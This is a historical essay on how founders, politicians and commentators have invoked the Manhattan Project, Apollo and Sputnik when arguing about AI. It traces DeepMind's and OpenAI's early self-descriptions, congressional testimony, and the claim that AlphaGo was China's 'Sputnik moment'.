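# Calls for a Manhattan Project or Apollo Programme for AI: A History of the Rhetoric

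## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Sputnik as political comparisons

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, between 1942 and 1946. The Apollo programme was the public American effort that landed people on the Moon, from 1969 to 1972. Since about 2010, company founders, politicians and commentators have proposed one or the other as a model for artificial intelligence (AI). They often also cite Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch shocked the United States into a burst of spending and legislation.

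People who make these comparisons want different things. In 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to ask whether the firm should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", meaning a private laboratory that might develop AI before Google did. In 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. In 2025 the US Energy Department called the national push on AI a second Manhattan Project.

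Such appeals regularly refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and frontier AI. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary and some require it to outperform the best human minds at everything. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a system that qualifies one year may not qualify the next.

### The Manhattan Project

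The bomb programme began with private lobbying in 1939, when Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, urging the government to look into the military uses of uranium fission. Roosevelt set up a small committee, which achieved little for several years. Work sped up after encouraging calculations arrived from Britain and the United States entered the war. Roosevelt gave the bomb tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December, with the Army Corps of Engineers in charge. The Army tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission replaced the project in 1946. The dates from 1942 onward come from Stine (2009), *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a comparison written for members of Congress.

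Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research for Roosevelt, guessed in December 1942 that the bomb would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion, as the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013). Employment on the project peaked in June 1944 at around 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand, and most of them did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

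Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) breaks down spending to the end of 1945 by site. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 63% and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, another 21%. Los Alamos, the best-known site, where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the weapon, took 4%. Almost three-quarters of the total went on building plants and other one-off costs rather than running costs. Oppenheimer made the same point when he told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". An AI programme with these proportions would spend most of its money on construction.

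Congress, meanwhile, knew almost nothing about the project. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", so the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Officials sent away members who asked questions, including Senator Harry Truman. By February 1944 the project needed more money than those funds could provide, and congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine describes as essentially a blank cheque. Despite the secrecy, Soviet spies penetrated the project deeply.

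### Sputnik and the American response

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It weighed 184 pounds, far more than any satellite the United States was developing. The Soviets also tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile that year. According to the State Department's *Sputnik, 1957*, the launch fed a fear that the American military had fallen behind in technology generally. President Dwight Eisenhower played down the event in public but increased spending on space. The first American attempt to launch a satellite blew up on the launch pad that December. The second, Explorer, reached orbit on 31 January 1958.

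New institutions followed within the year. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) dates from 7 February 1958, and DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* traces the agency's origin to the satellite. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, the civilian space agency, on 29 July, according to Space.com's *50 Years Ago*. The *National Defense Education Act of 1958* became law on 2 September. Among other things, it paid for 1,000 graduate fellowships in its first year and 1,500 in each of the next three.

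According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, a Senate committee clerk named Stewart McClure suggested after Sputnik's launch that promoting the bill that became the education act as a defence measure would improve its chances of passing. The bill's two sponsors renamed it accordingly. Advocates had found that a shock from abroad could help pass a bill that had little to do with satellites.

A "Sputnik moment" has come to mean any technical success by a rival that jolts a country into action. Sputnik was an event, whereas the Manhattan Project and Apollo were programmes, so someone who declares a Sputnik moment is saying that the country is behind and must respond, but not yet how. The alarm can also be exaggerated. In the 1960 election, American politicians campaigned effectively on a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour that turned out not to exist.

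### Apollo

John F. Kennedy won that election, and in April 1961 the Soviets embarrassed the new president by making Yuri Gagarin the first human in space. Kennedy asked for a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win" (quoted in The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*). He chose the Moon partly because it was far enough away that the Soviet head start would matter less. On 25 May he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man there and returning him safely "before this decade is out".

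The speech, reprinted in NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, differs sharply from Bush's memo to Roosevelt. Kennedy named the goal and the deadline. He put the cost at $531 million for the first year and an estimated seven to nine billion dollars more over the next five, and told Congress that it would be better not to go at all than to go half way. He also acknowledged that the country was taking an extra risk by trying "in full view of the world". Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, and five more crews landed after it, the last in December 1972. The word "moonshot" comes from this programme and means a costly effort towards one ambitious and clearly stated technical goal.

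The Planetary Society puts Apollo's cost from 1960 to 1973 at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Stine uses a lower NASA figure of $19.4 billion. Analysts disagree about what to count, and the larger sum includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. Charles Fishman, a journalist who has written a book about the programme, put the workforce at 410,000 people in testimony that the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology published in *The Legacy of Apollo* (2020).

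Apollo divided Americans in the 1960s, although many now remember it as something the whole country wanted. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that through the decade most Americans did not think Apollo was worth the cost, and that 45% to 60% thought the government was spending too much on space. Only a poll taken at the time of the first landing, in July 1969, found a majority in favour, with 53% saying the result justified the expense. By April 1970, 39% said the landing had been worth the money and 56% said it had not, according to a Harris survey cited by The New Atlantis. Launius concludes that the government went to the Moon for hard political reasons and that the public mostly put up with it.

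The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both crash programmes, in which a government spends far more than usual to reach a technical goal quickly. Stine calculates that each took 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in its peak year. Apollo took the larger share of federal spending, 2.2% against 1.0%, because the wartime budget was much bigger relative to the economy. With American GDP at roughly $30 trillion in 2025, 0.4% would be about $120 billion a year. People tend to overstate these figures. At the 2019 hearing where Fishman testified, one congressman recalled spending 4% of GDP in the days of Apollo. A colleague wondered whether 4% was instead NASA's entire share of the federal budget, and Fishman confirmed that it was.

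### From historical event to figure of speech

For decades after the war, few writers used the Manhattan Project as a model for other efforts. Wellerstein searched Google's collection of digitised books for "a Manhattan Project for" and "a new Manhattan Project" in American English. Both phrases were rare during the Cold War and became more common only after the Soviet Union fell. By 2013 he was getting a Google alert about a new call almost every week. He listed calls for Manhattan Projects for cancer, AIDS, fusion power, cybersecurity, nutritional supplements and protecting Manhattan from the sea, but none for AI.

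The word counts give only a rough picture because they cover books, which lag behind speeches and newspapers. They also do not show why the phrase spread when it did. One guess is that the bomb was an awkward symbol of good government while thousands of warheads stood ready for use, and became a more comfortable one afterwards.

A House bill of January 2009, the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence, would have had the president convene a summit and the Energy Department award cash prizes for progress toward seven goals, including cheaper biofuel, carbon capture, nuclear waste treatment and working fusion. With its seven goals and its prizes, the plan did not much resemble the Army's work at Oak Ridge. In June the House rejected an amendment containing the bill's text by 256 votes to 172.

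Wellerstein also points out that nobody could have publicly called for the original Manhattan Project, because its security officers would have silenced them. People who campaign publicly for a new one are therefore asking for a kind of project defined by the public's exclusion from it. He attributes most of what went wrong with the project to that exclusion. Its cost rose fivefold without public debate. Its purpose also changed. The scientists had started work on the bomb as a deterrent because they feared a German one, but the government used it on Japan, which had no such weapon. A group of scientists in Chicago tried to open a discussion of that change, but the people in charge never took their proposals seriously. There was no committee to consider what would happen after the war until May 1945, and the United States came out of the war with no coherent policy on atomic energy at home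 or abroad.

He suggests other models, with reservations about each. Many people at the time saw Apollo as extravagant Cold War propaganda, but unlike the Manhattan Project, it did not kill tens of thousands of civilians. The War on Cancer looks like a failure because cancer still kills so many people, though he thinks that judgment is probably unfair. The Human Genome Project brought government laboratories, universities and companies together on a goal that yielded little by itself but produced many tools for later use.

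Wellerstein concedes that hardly anyone who invokes the Manhattan Project means all this by it. That weakens his objection to speakers who only mean "large and well funded", though it doesn't explain why they choose a bomb project as their comparison. He also makes an exception for threats comparable to the feared Nazi atomic bomb. Some of those who now want a Manhattan Project for AI believe they face such a threat, either from the technology or from whoever masters it first. His essay gives them reasons to be cautious about asking for such a project, but it does not refute their case for one.

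### Six claims and three purposes

Someone who calls for a Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme for AI may be making any of several claims, and can hold one without the others.

The simplest claim is that the government should spend a great deal. A proposal for a few billion dollars falls far short of either programme's 0.4% of GDP, whatever its title. A separate claim is that the work is urgent, which affects how the money is spent. When time is short, it can make sense to fund rival methods at once rather than wait to learn which is better. The Manhattan Project produced both uranium and plutonium for this reason, and Kennedy proposed developing liquid-fuel and solid-fuel boosters side by side.

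Stine names energy research's lack of a single goal as a critical difference from the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and thinks such differences may limit how useful the comparison is for energy policy. A bomb and a Moon landing were definite goals, while energy research had to pursue diverse supply, commercial viability and a cleaner environment, which sometimes conflicted. AGI is a less definite goal than it sounds, because people who disagree about its definition will also disagree about whether anyone has built it.

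The comparisons also imply state direction, but this is a narrower claim than it seems. The Army and NASA set the objectives, but private contractors did much of the work, so neither programme required the government to own the companies. The government was, however, the customer for both the bomb and the Moon rocket. Companies sell frontier AI to businesses and the public, so in this respect it is closer to energy, where Stine notes that a new technology has to succeed in the market.

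The Manhattan Project was secret, while Apollo was public, so a speaker who invokes both leaves open whether an AI programme should be secret. Both programmes aimed to beat a rival. But Germany, the Manhattan Project's original rival, never made a serious effort to build a bomb, and the American programme continued after its original reason had gone.

Calls for a Manhattan Project or Apollo Programme for AI broadly concern capabilities, security or safety. Advocates of a capabilities programme want the state to speed up the building of more powerful AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the Manhattan model to race to AGI. Advocates of a security programme want the state to apply AI to defence, or to protect AI from theft and sabotage. In the same year, Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, of the defence software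 company Palantir, called for a new Manhattan Project to keep the best battlefield AI in the hands of the United States and its allies. Advocates of a safety programme want research that keeps AI reliable and under human control. In 2023 Hammond proposed that the government bring the leading AI companies together for that purpose.

The uses can overlap. A secret government laboratory racing to build AGI would serve the first two, and its supporters might well add that it would be safer than leaving the work to competing companies. Altman's email does not fit neatly into any of them, because he was not asking the government for anything.

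### How much an analogy can do

Maas (2023) argues in *AI is Like…*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, that the choice of comparison matters, and describes five points at which metaphors affect a technology. They influence what engineers and investors try to build, how scholars study the results, which issues reach the political agenda, which remedies policymakers consider, and how legislators and courts apply the law.

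In the early 1950s Soviet ideologists attacked cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience and rejected its comparison of people with machines. Soviet researchers came to treat computers as tools for thinking with, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. DARPA, by contrast, spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a programme to achieve "machines that think". The US military long described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this metaphor supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Maas also treats "frontier", in "frontier AI", as a metaphor, one that suggests danger and opportunity, and perhaps a wild territory with little organised oversight.

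Maas collects 55 analogies for AI, but neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo is among them. The nearest treats AI as a critical strategic asset, like nuclear weapons. The omission is understandable, since most of the 55 describe what AI is or does, whereas "a Manhattan Project for AI" describes what somebody should do about it. Maas comes closer when he discusses proposals for international AI bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or CERN, the European physics laboratory. These models carry assumptions about which problems need solving and whether a new institution could solve them. The Manhattan comparison probably does too. A legislator who hears it is likely to think of budgets, security clearances and a defined end point before product liability.

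A review of this kind cannot establish how strong the effect is. Many of its examples rest on other scholars' arguments that a metaphor mattered in a particular case, and people often pick a metaphor because they already favour the policy that goes with it. A collection of cases in which a metaphor seems to have mattered also leaves out slogans that had no effect. The clearest test that Maas reports is a 2011 experiment on attitudes to crime. Most participants favoured law-and-order measures whether they read of crime as a "beast" or a "virus", but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which gave more weight to public-health measures.

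The effect of a bill's name is harder to judge from real legislation than from an experiment. McClure expected the word "defense" to help the education bill of 1958, and the bill passed. But it passed within a year of Sputnik, when Congress was looking for ways to respond, so nobody can say how it would have fared under its old name. The energy bill of 2009, which had the Manhattan Project in its title, lost by 84 votes.

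## How DeepMind and OpenAI described themselves, 2010–2019

By 2015 the founders of two private laboratories were applying these comparisons to their own work, when few politicians had applied either one to AI. Congress held its first hearing devoted solely to AI in November 2016, according to *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, a release from Sen. Ted Cruz's office.

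### DeepMind as an Apollo programme

Demis Hassabis, a former video-game designer with a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for £300 million to £400 million, according to press reports. The next year Hassabis told a Google conference that the founders had wanted to create "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI", as IBTimes UK (2015) reported. He said this five years after the founding, and DeepMind had worked more or less in stealth until the sale, so the phrase may or may not go back to 2010.

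Hassabis kept using the Apollo comparison. *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015) reports that he called DeepMind both an Apollo programme and a "moon-shot project" at the British Museum in November 2015. He repeated the Apollo comparison in a lecture at the University of Oxford in February 2016. Over the same period, DeepMind grew from just over 100 research scientists to almost 150, and then to about 200 scientists and engineers. Apollo's workforce had been about two thousand times as large, but Hassabis thought 200 probably made DeepMind one of the largest concentrations of AI talent anywhere.

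So he meant that a company could gather an unusual number of specialists, give them one distant goal and pay for it privately, not that it would match NASA in size. The goal was to "solve intelligence" and then use the result to solve everything else. He also wanted DeepMind to combine the blue-sky thinking and cross-disciplinary collaboration of universities with the focus, energy and money of the best start-ups.

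Hassabis's Oxford lecture makes the comparison with Apollo more concrete than the slogan does. He explained that a very ambitious long-term goal makes short-term measures of progress more important, and that DeepMind had a whole team working on benchmarks. NASA had also worked towards the Moon through a series of intermediate flights. Old Atari games suited DeepMind as benchmarks because they keep score. Its program received only the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score, and the same program had to learn every game without adjustment. After about a day of practice, it played Space Invaders better than any human.

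DeepMind also lacked Apollo's deadline and clear end point. Hassabis told the museum audience that human-level general AI was "many decades away", whereas Kennedy had given NASA less than nine years. It is also unclear what would count as solving intelligence. The comparison held up better on openness. DeepMind published almost everything, though Hassabis warned that this might not always continue, and it had ruled out military and intelligence uses of its work.

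Hassabis hoped to manage the dangers of powerful AI by getting the best developers onto a single team, an idea "sometimes likened to a Manhattan Project", according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a book about him. It is unclear from that wording whether Hassabis made the comparison himself. The appeal was that a single project would have nobody to race against, so it could be careful.

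Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where they heard the laboratory's plans. According to the book, Hassabis believed that they then used this information to double-cross him by backing a competitor, OpenAI.

### Altman's email to Musk

OpenAI started with an email that Sam Altman sent Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, reproduces the text. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He asked whether Y Combinator might start "a Manhattan Project for AI".

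He thought such a project could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, and staff would receive "startup-like compensation" if the project worked. The project would obey all regulation and "aggressively support" it. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

By 24 June Altman had a fuller plan. The laboratory would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View, California. Altman proposed a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that required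 when it was not obvious. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's companies, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk agreed to all of it.

Altman's plan had little in common with the original Manhattan Project. It was urgent and had a rival, but the rival was an American company rather than an enemy state, and the government's only role was to regulate. Altman mainly wanted to bring scientists together, as at Los Alamos, without an equivalent of the industrial plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

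The email became public only about a decade later, through the lawsuit between Musk and Altman. Musk had stepped down as OpenAI's co-chair in 2018 and founded a competing company in 2023. Tech Emails, an archive of technology-industry correspondence, lists the email among the documents from *Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI published further emails in 2024 to rebut Musk's account. Litigants choose what to release with a case in mind, so the released emails may give a lopsided picture of what the founders discussed, though the wording of the May email is not in doubt.

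### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. Greg Brockman, its co-founder and technology chief, had wanted the launch text to present a neutral group that cared about humanity winning "rather than any particular group or company". Musk also wanted it to appeal to the general public. He objected to announcing $100 million in funding because it would sound "hopeless" beside the budgets of Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. Two months after the launch, Altman asked him for $20 million a year for three years, according to Tech Emails.

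Three days before the launch, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs. Altman's version described a nonprofit research company that would advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity as a whole. Because it had no financial obligations, the company could spread AI technology as broadly as possible and keep it from being concentrated in a few hands. The draft also described the outcome as uncertain and the pay as low compared with what others would offer.

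Altman's draft of the public announcement kept the nonprofit and the wide sharing of benefits from the private May email, but left out the Manhattan Project, Google and the belief that nobody could stop AI. Musk said bluntly that the announcement was meant "to attract top talent". Telling researchers they were joining a race might have put some of them off, although the emails do not give that as a reason for the omission.

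The line about pay was true by the standards of the field. OpenAI initially offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year plus shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, and the next day OpenAI added $100,000 to each salary. In his congratulations to the team, Musk wrote that larger organisations had them "outmanned and outgunned".

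The founders' private view of openness soon differed from the impression they gave in public. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as the laboratory came closer to building AI. He argued that everyone should share in the benefits, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything helped with recruitment for the time being. Musk agreed. They did not hide this view entirely. Two months later Brockman drafted a reply to a magazine's fact-checker explaining that OpenAI might not always release its research immediately.

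### From scientists to machines, and then to governments

OpenAI's founders soon concluded that they would need large amounts of computing hardware. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that large computer clusters mattered less. By July 2017 he was arguing that hardware limited what researchers could discover. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, with spending to rise exponentially after that, and thought that less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately be enough to build AGI. OpenAI (2024), in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing.

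Days after Sutskever's memo, Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes" to get OpenAI's work. Brockman replied with a three-stage path. OpenAI would remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company working on both research and hardware in 2018, and later, at a date he marked only with two question marks, become a "government project". Altman's 2015 plan had not included the state, but within about two years the founders were considering a role for it, at least in this email.

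If a later press account is right, Altman was also using the comparison with the government by then. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala 2026) summarises a *New Yorker* report that in 2017, while seeking public money for OpenAI, he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". The officials found no evidence of such a programme, and one of them called the claim a "sales pitch". In 2015 the comparison had cast OpenAI as the Manhattan Project and Google as the rival it had to beat, but now the Manhattan Project was China's and the United States was supposed to fund OpenAI in response. The claim worked like a declaration of a Sputnik moment, but because there was no demonstrated achievement behind it, it was closer to the "missile gap" of 1960.

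The same *New Yorker* investigation reported that, in OpenAI's early years, Brockman responded to a presentation by a policy adviser, Page Hedley, on ways to avoid a global AI arms race by suggesting that OpenAI could make money by playing world powers against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later at its competitor Anthropic, called the plan a prisoner's dilemma in which it would become dangerous for any one country not to fund OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other*, OpenAI calls this characterisation "ridiculous" and maintains that people only discussed ideas at a high level.

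### Brockman's testimony to Congress

Greg Brockman of OpenAI testified at a Senate hearing on AI in November 2016. The chairman, Ted Cruz, opened the hearing by likening AI's disruptive potential to that of the Industrial Revolution, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016). *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman's written evidence, compared AI with the internet, whose builders had added security only as an afterthought. It did not invoke the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

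Brockman made modest requests of the government: maintain or increase funding for basic research, run public contests and measure progress, and coordinate with companies on safety, security and ethics. Unclassified federal spending on AI-related technology had been about $1.1 billion in 2015. Even four times that sum would have been well under a tenth of the cost of a programme as large, relative to the economy, as Apollo or the Manhattan Project. Brockman insisted that the United States must lead in AI, but he wanted countries and companies to cooperate on open basic research and compete over applications.

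Brockman again avoided both comparisons in June 2018, in his written *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* for a House hearing and in his spoken answers, transcribed in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Members gave him several chances to make them. Lamar Smith, the committee's chairman, had compared Chinese and European spending plans with American ones. Another member asked whether losing dominance in AI would leave the country badly placed, and Brockman answered yes. But when a third raised the possibility of a dedicated federal agency, he said that existing agencies would be enough. He suggested that thinking about AGI in 2018 was like thinking about the internet in the late 1950s. He eventually invoked Apollo in 2025, in connection with OpenAI's Stargate data centres.

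In the written testimony, Brockman warned that a military arms race towards AGI would pressure developers to deploy it before checking that it was safe. He cited a commitment in OpenAI's charter to assist, and not compete with, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. He added that companies and "hopefully governments" should come together under one roof in some form before anyone built AGI. This proposal resembled Hassabis's hope for a single team, which OpenAI's founding had helped to end.

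Hedley's presentation suggests that people inside OpenAI argued about racing, and the witness before the House may have been describing one side of an unsettled dispute. The 2017 emails and the *New Yorker*'s account lend some support to the view that OpenAI spoke of cooperation in public and of races in private, but OpenAI also raised concerns about racing throughout its policy work.

### Altman's 2019 remark

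Altman returned to the comparison over dinner with a *New York Times* reporter in 2019, describing the American effort to build the atomic bomb as a "project on the scale of OpenAI — the level of ambition we aspire to". He also paraphrased Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible." The newspaper published the conversation in 2023, as Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare* (2023) reported. Other company leaders also began making Oppenheimer comparisons that year.

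Altman's own explanation makes clear that his first remark was about ambition. As a comparison of size it would have been absurd, since Sutskever's plan had called for 120 employees at the start of 2019, about a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. The Oppenheimer line is more revealing, because it restates the premise of the 2015 email, that AI will come whatever anyone decides.

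The history of the bomb does not clearly support that premise. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, yet no serious German bomb programme followed. The United States built a bomb because its president approved the project and its army paid for enormous factories. But the Soviet Union had its own bomb by 1949, and it is hard to see how American restraint alone would have prevented the weapon for long.

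### What the comparison did for the laboratories

The effect of these phrases is easy to exaggerate. Altman made his "Manhattan Project" comparison to one reader, Musk, who already feared what Google might do with AI, and nobody can show that the wording persuaded him. Hassabis's Apollo comparison had a larger audience. It gave scientists a reason to join DeepMind, and to stay after its sale to Google, that had nothing to do with advertising revenue. It also made a goal many decades away sound like a matter of organisation. Recruits may not have believed it, and the salary negotiations at OpenAI show that money still mattered, even to candidates who liked the mission.

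On a generous reading, both men took what was admirable in the old programmes and left the rest. Hassabis wanted NASA's patience in pursuing a hard goal, but excluded military work. Altman wanted an exceptional team, along with a nonprofit structure, support for regulation and pay that did not reward researchers for any particular invention. By November 2015 he was also proposing bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. If Google would otherwise develop AGI without a serious competitor, a second laboratory bound by such rules could look like a safeguard.

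The weak point is the step from "someone will build it" to "we should build it first". A new laboratory also speeds up the others, or at least gives them a reason to hurry, and Altman did not consider this in his email. OpenAI's founders felt the pressure almost at once. In February 2016 Musk wrote that the company would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". Unlike the original Manhattan Project, which had pooled American and British work, OpenAI divided the field.

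Leaving out the state also removed the only part of the Manhattan Project that was accountable to voters, however poorly. Roosevelt hid the bomb from Congress, but he was an elected president. Under the June 2015 plan, five private citizens would have decided the hard cases about a technology they expected to transform the world. OpenAI did not adopt that arrangement as written, and Brockman told the House in 2018 that such questions should not rest "solely" with "people like me".

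## AlphaGo and China's "Sputnik moment", 2016–2018

A foreign rival had alarmed American AI researchers once before. In October 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could converse, learn and draw inferences. The government planned to spend about $450 million and expected companies to at least match that, according to *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984). Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, warned in their 1983 book on the project that it could make Japan the dominant industrial power. They wanted the United States to respond with "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future", a line that the historian Colin Garvey quotes in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018).

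The threat was smaller than the book made it sound. *Physics Today* (1984) reported that the American industry accounted for 85 of the 87 most powerful computers running outside the communist world. The Japanese institute had about 40 researchers, and when the AI pioneer John McCarthy visited and asked who was working on common-sense reasoning, he learned that nobody was. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, McCarthy (1983) also explained why an American response could not be an "Apollo-style project". Apollo's managers had started with a complete plan that needed no new scientific discoveries, so they could cut whatever did not serve it. McCarthy thought such ruthless cutting would be disastrous in AI, because nobody could predict which research would turn out to matter.

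Congress listened to Feigenbaum. DARPA was then seeking money for Strategic Computing, its billion-dollar programme to build machines that think. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, and the programme's originator, Robert Kahn, had both visited Japan. According to Roland's *Strategic Computing* (2002), they came home convinced that the Japanese were far behind and taking the wrong approach. Cooper still invoked the Japanese threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted. Congress approved the programme that December.

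Pan Yunhe, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, wrote *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016) to persuade China to start a national effort of its own. He counted Japan's project among the three great setbacks in AI's history, reporting that it had spent $850 million by 1992 without a breakthrough on its key technical problems. He concluded that new ideas and software should lead, with hardware in support.

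### The two matches

By the time Pan's article appeared, China had also had a shock. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, four games to one. Go is more than 2,500 years old, and scholars in ancient China had to master it. The board allows more positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so no computer can win by checking every line of play. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge who was winning, and improved by playing against itself.

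Kai-Fu Lee, in *AI Superpowers* (2018), says that more than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol, and that most Americans barely noticed them. In May 2017 AlphaGo played Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player and the best in the world. Ke lost every game and wiped away tears during the match. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017) reports that Beijing blocked live coverage of the defeat, whereas Americans in 1957 could watch Sputnik cross the night sky. If either match affected the Chinese public as Sputnik had affected Americans, it was probably the one against Lee Sedol, even though he was not Chinese.

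### The plan of July 2017

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives targets for three dates:

| By | Research and technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
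| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and a world lead in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | A world lead in theory, technology and applications, with China as the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. The State Council also wanted the first ethical norms for AI by 2020, and the first AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI's security risks by 2025.

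According to the plan, China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents but lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The State Council gave companies the main role in choosing technologies and setting product standards. It also invoked the socialist system's advantage in concentrating forces on major undertakings, the idea behind China's "whole-nation system".

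Kennedy had asked for one achievement that anybody could verify. The Chinese plan's targets were mostly industry sizes and international rankings, and none set a deadline for AGI. The plan therefore does not match the "AGI Manhattan Project" that Sam Altman reportedly described to American intelligence officials that year, although a secret programme would not appear in a published plan.

### How the phrase spread

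When the plan came out, the *New York Times* reported on it and spoke anonymously to two professors who had advised the government on AI. According to Quartz's summary (2017), they said that the Go defeats had played a role in the State Council's ambitions. Axios credited the *Times* with the idea that the "Go debacle" had led China to a Sputnik moment.

The claim soon became stronger. On 3 August The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI superpower* (2017) called AlphaGo "the second Sputnik" and reported that the games had galvanised China's politicians. It added that the two professors had helped to shape the plan, so they were well placed to know its origins. But two unnamed advisers are limited evidence of how the government reached its decision.

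Lee did more than anyone to popularise the comparison. He had trained as an AI researcher in the United States and ran a venture capital fund in Zhongguancun, the Beijing district often likened to Silicon Valley. The fund invested in Chinese AI companies, which gave him a commercial interest in the story. He wrote that people in Zhongguancun had found AlphaGo's victories "both a challenge and an inspiration", and that the matches became China's "Sputnik Moment". His evidence came mainly from investors and entrepreneurs, and he conceded that the excitement "didn't quite rival" America's reaction to Sputnik. He also noted that the plan came less than two months after Ke's defeat, which invites readers to infer that one led to the other.

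American magazines repeated his account, and Newsweek (2019) retold it alongside the founding of NASA and Kennedy's pledge to reach the Moon. The most dramatic version appeared in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020), by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and a co-author. The paper described a jolt "as dramatic as" the Soviet launch and, citing Lee's book, said that China's effort began with President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the Go champion's defeat. According to the paper, Xi declared that China had to lead in AI and set the targets himself. Lee's own passage on the matches does not mention Xi, and three years earlier the Go defeats had been described as having "played a role" in China's effort. The paper also misdates Lee Sedol's defeat to 2017 at one point.

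### Did AlphaGo cause the plan?

Ke Jie's defeat almost certainly did not prompt the State Council's AI plan. The council completed the plan on 8 July 2017, only weeks after the match, and no government could write such a detailed plan for research, industry, education, defence and law from nothing in that time. The Lee Sedol match is more likely to have prompted it, because it took place 16 months before the plan was published.

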